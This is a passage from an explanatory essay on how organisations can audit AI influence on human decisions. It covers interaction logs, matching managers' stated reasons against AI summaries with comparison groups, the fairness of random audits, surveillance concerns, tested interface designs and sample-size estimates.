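Logs show who raised an idea first, but not whether the other person would have thought of it anyway. The manager might always have wanted five years' experience. A log also leaves out anything she asked a chatbot on her own phone. CoTrace tracks goals that somebody put into words, so an agent that picks a statistical method without mentioning it could score low even if the choice is important.

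Even with a good record of AI use, people can disagree about how to respond to it. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review how two students had used AI on an assignment. The reviewers saw broadly similar patterns of use, but one lowered the first student's mark from 100 to 0 and the other left it at 100.

### Comparing stated reasons with the AI's arguments

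The company can also list the arguments in each summary and check how many appear in the manager's written reasons. The people doing the matching shouldn't know which summary she saw, or they may find the overlap they expect.

As with the Greenfields analysts, some explanations would overlap with the summary even if managers borrowed nothing from it, so the company needs a comparison group. Suppose 50% of managers mention thin experience after reading a summary that raises it, and 20% do so after reading a version that leaves it out. The summary then accounts for the point appearing in about 30% of the explanations, but a company with no comparison group would have attributed all 50% to it. Argument matching therefore works best when added to a random audit, which already provides the comparison group.

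An organisation can detect AI influence on the reasons for a decision even when the decision is unchanged. Two managers may reject a candidate they would have rejected without the AI, but give her a reason that came from it. This matters if she then spends a year working on the wrong weakness.

The method can't detect influence that leaves no trace in the reasons, such as the effect of a suggested 6 or of an alternative that the AI never mentioned. A borrowed argument also doesn't prove that the AI changed the decision, because a manager may decide first and look for a justification afterwards. If she has a chatbot write up her reasons, they may match the summary only because similar models wrote both.

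### What an employer may fairly do

A random lean is defensible only if both options are acceptable to everyone they affect. That condition was easy to meet at Greenfields, where the farms were invented. But a real candidate who loses a job because of a coin flip has good grounds for complaint, even if a reasonable manager could have decided either way. The company could run the audit on old applications with the names removed, although managers may take less care when nobody's job depends on the answer.

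Hiding the AI's output in live cases is easier to defend, unless the tool prevents serious mistakes. A manager without a summary is only doing what she did before the company bought the tool, but a hospital that hides a reliable warning about drug interactions is putting patients at risk to collect data.

Staff should know that audits take place and roughly what they involve, but not which cases are being audited. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual. But if the audits are permanent, staff will always work with that knowledge, so the results still describe how the company makes decisions. If the audits were secret, an analyst who discovered that her agent had argued for a randomly chosen side might stop trusting it on questions where it is right.

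Logs carry the risk of workplace surveillance, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A full record of prompts shows who asked basic questions, who was slow, and who changed their mind. Employees who expect managers to hold this against them will move their questions to private accounts, and the company will lose the record. Kim and colleagues think their tool is most appropriate where people have consented to the use of their logs. An employer could also report results only for groups, delete logs after a fixed period, and keep them from anyone who assesses performance, as far as its legal record-keeping duties allow.

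Auditing every decision would be wasteful. The decisions most worth auditing are those that really need a person's own judgment. KIberblick reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues advise teams to agree on which decisions these are and set aside time for them.

### Which design changes researchers have tested

An organisation that finds more influence than it wants can change how the AI presents its output. One promising change is to show people the options an agent did not choose. In an experiment reported in *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), 48 people doing data analysis tasks with an agent rarely thought of alternatives unprompted, but relied on the agent less when the screen displayed some. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated article about two studies of such displays, reports that the displays also added review time or mental effort.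 Neither study involved real stakes or compared the display with an agent that asks questions first.

In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, participants felt less pressure to conform when one AI on a panel dissented, but wide disagreement among the AIs confused them. The level of agreement depended on how the AIs judged each case rather than on assignment by the researchers, and cases on which the AIs disagree may be harder in other ways.

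Other ideas are still only proposals. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own, but their trial tested neither. The analysts who had already taken a side chose to do so, so they may have differed from the rest. Turner thinks a carefully written instruction file could make an agent state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might disagree. *Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends always displaying which outcome an agent is arguing for and whose objective that outcome serves. It also suggests asking users in advance what evidence would change their minds.

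A company could test any of these with the audit it already runs, by giving half of its managers the new design and comparing the two groups' flip rates. Detecting a difference between two flip rates takes more data than detecting a single flip rate, because chance affects both. If the old design has a flip rate of 20 points and the new one eliminates it, the company would need about 192 decisions for each lean under each design, or about 770 in total. Testing a design that only halved the flip rate would take about four times as many decisions.
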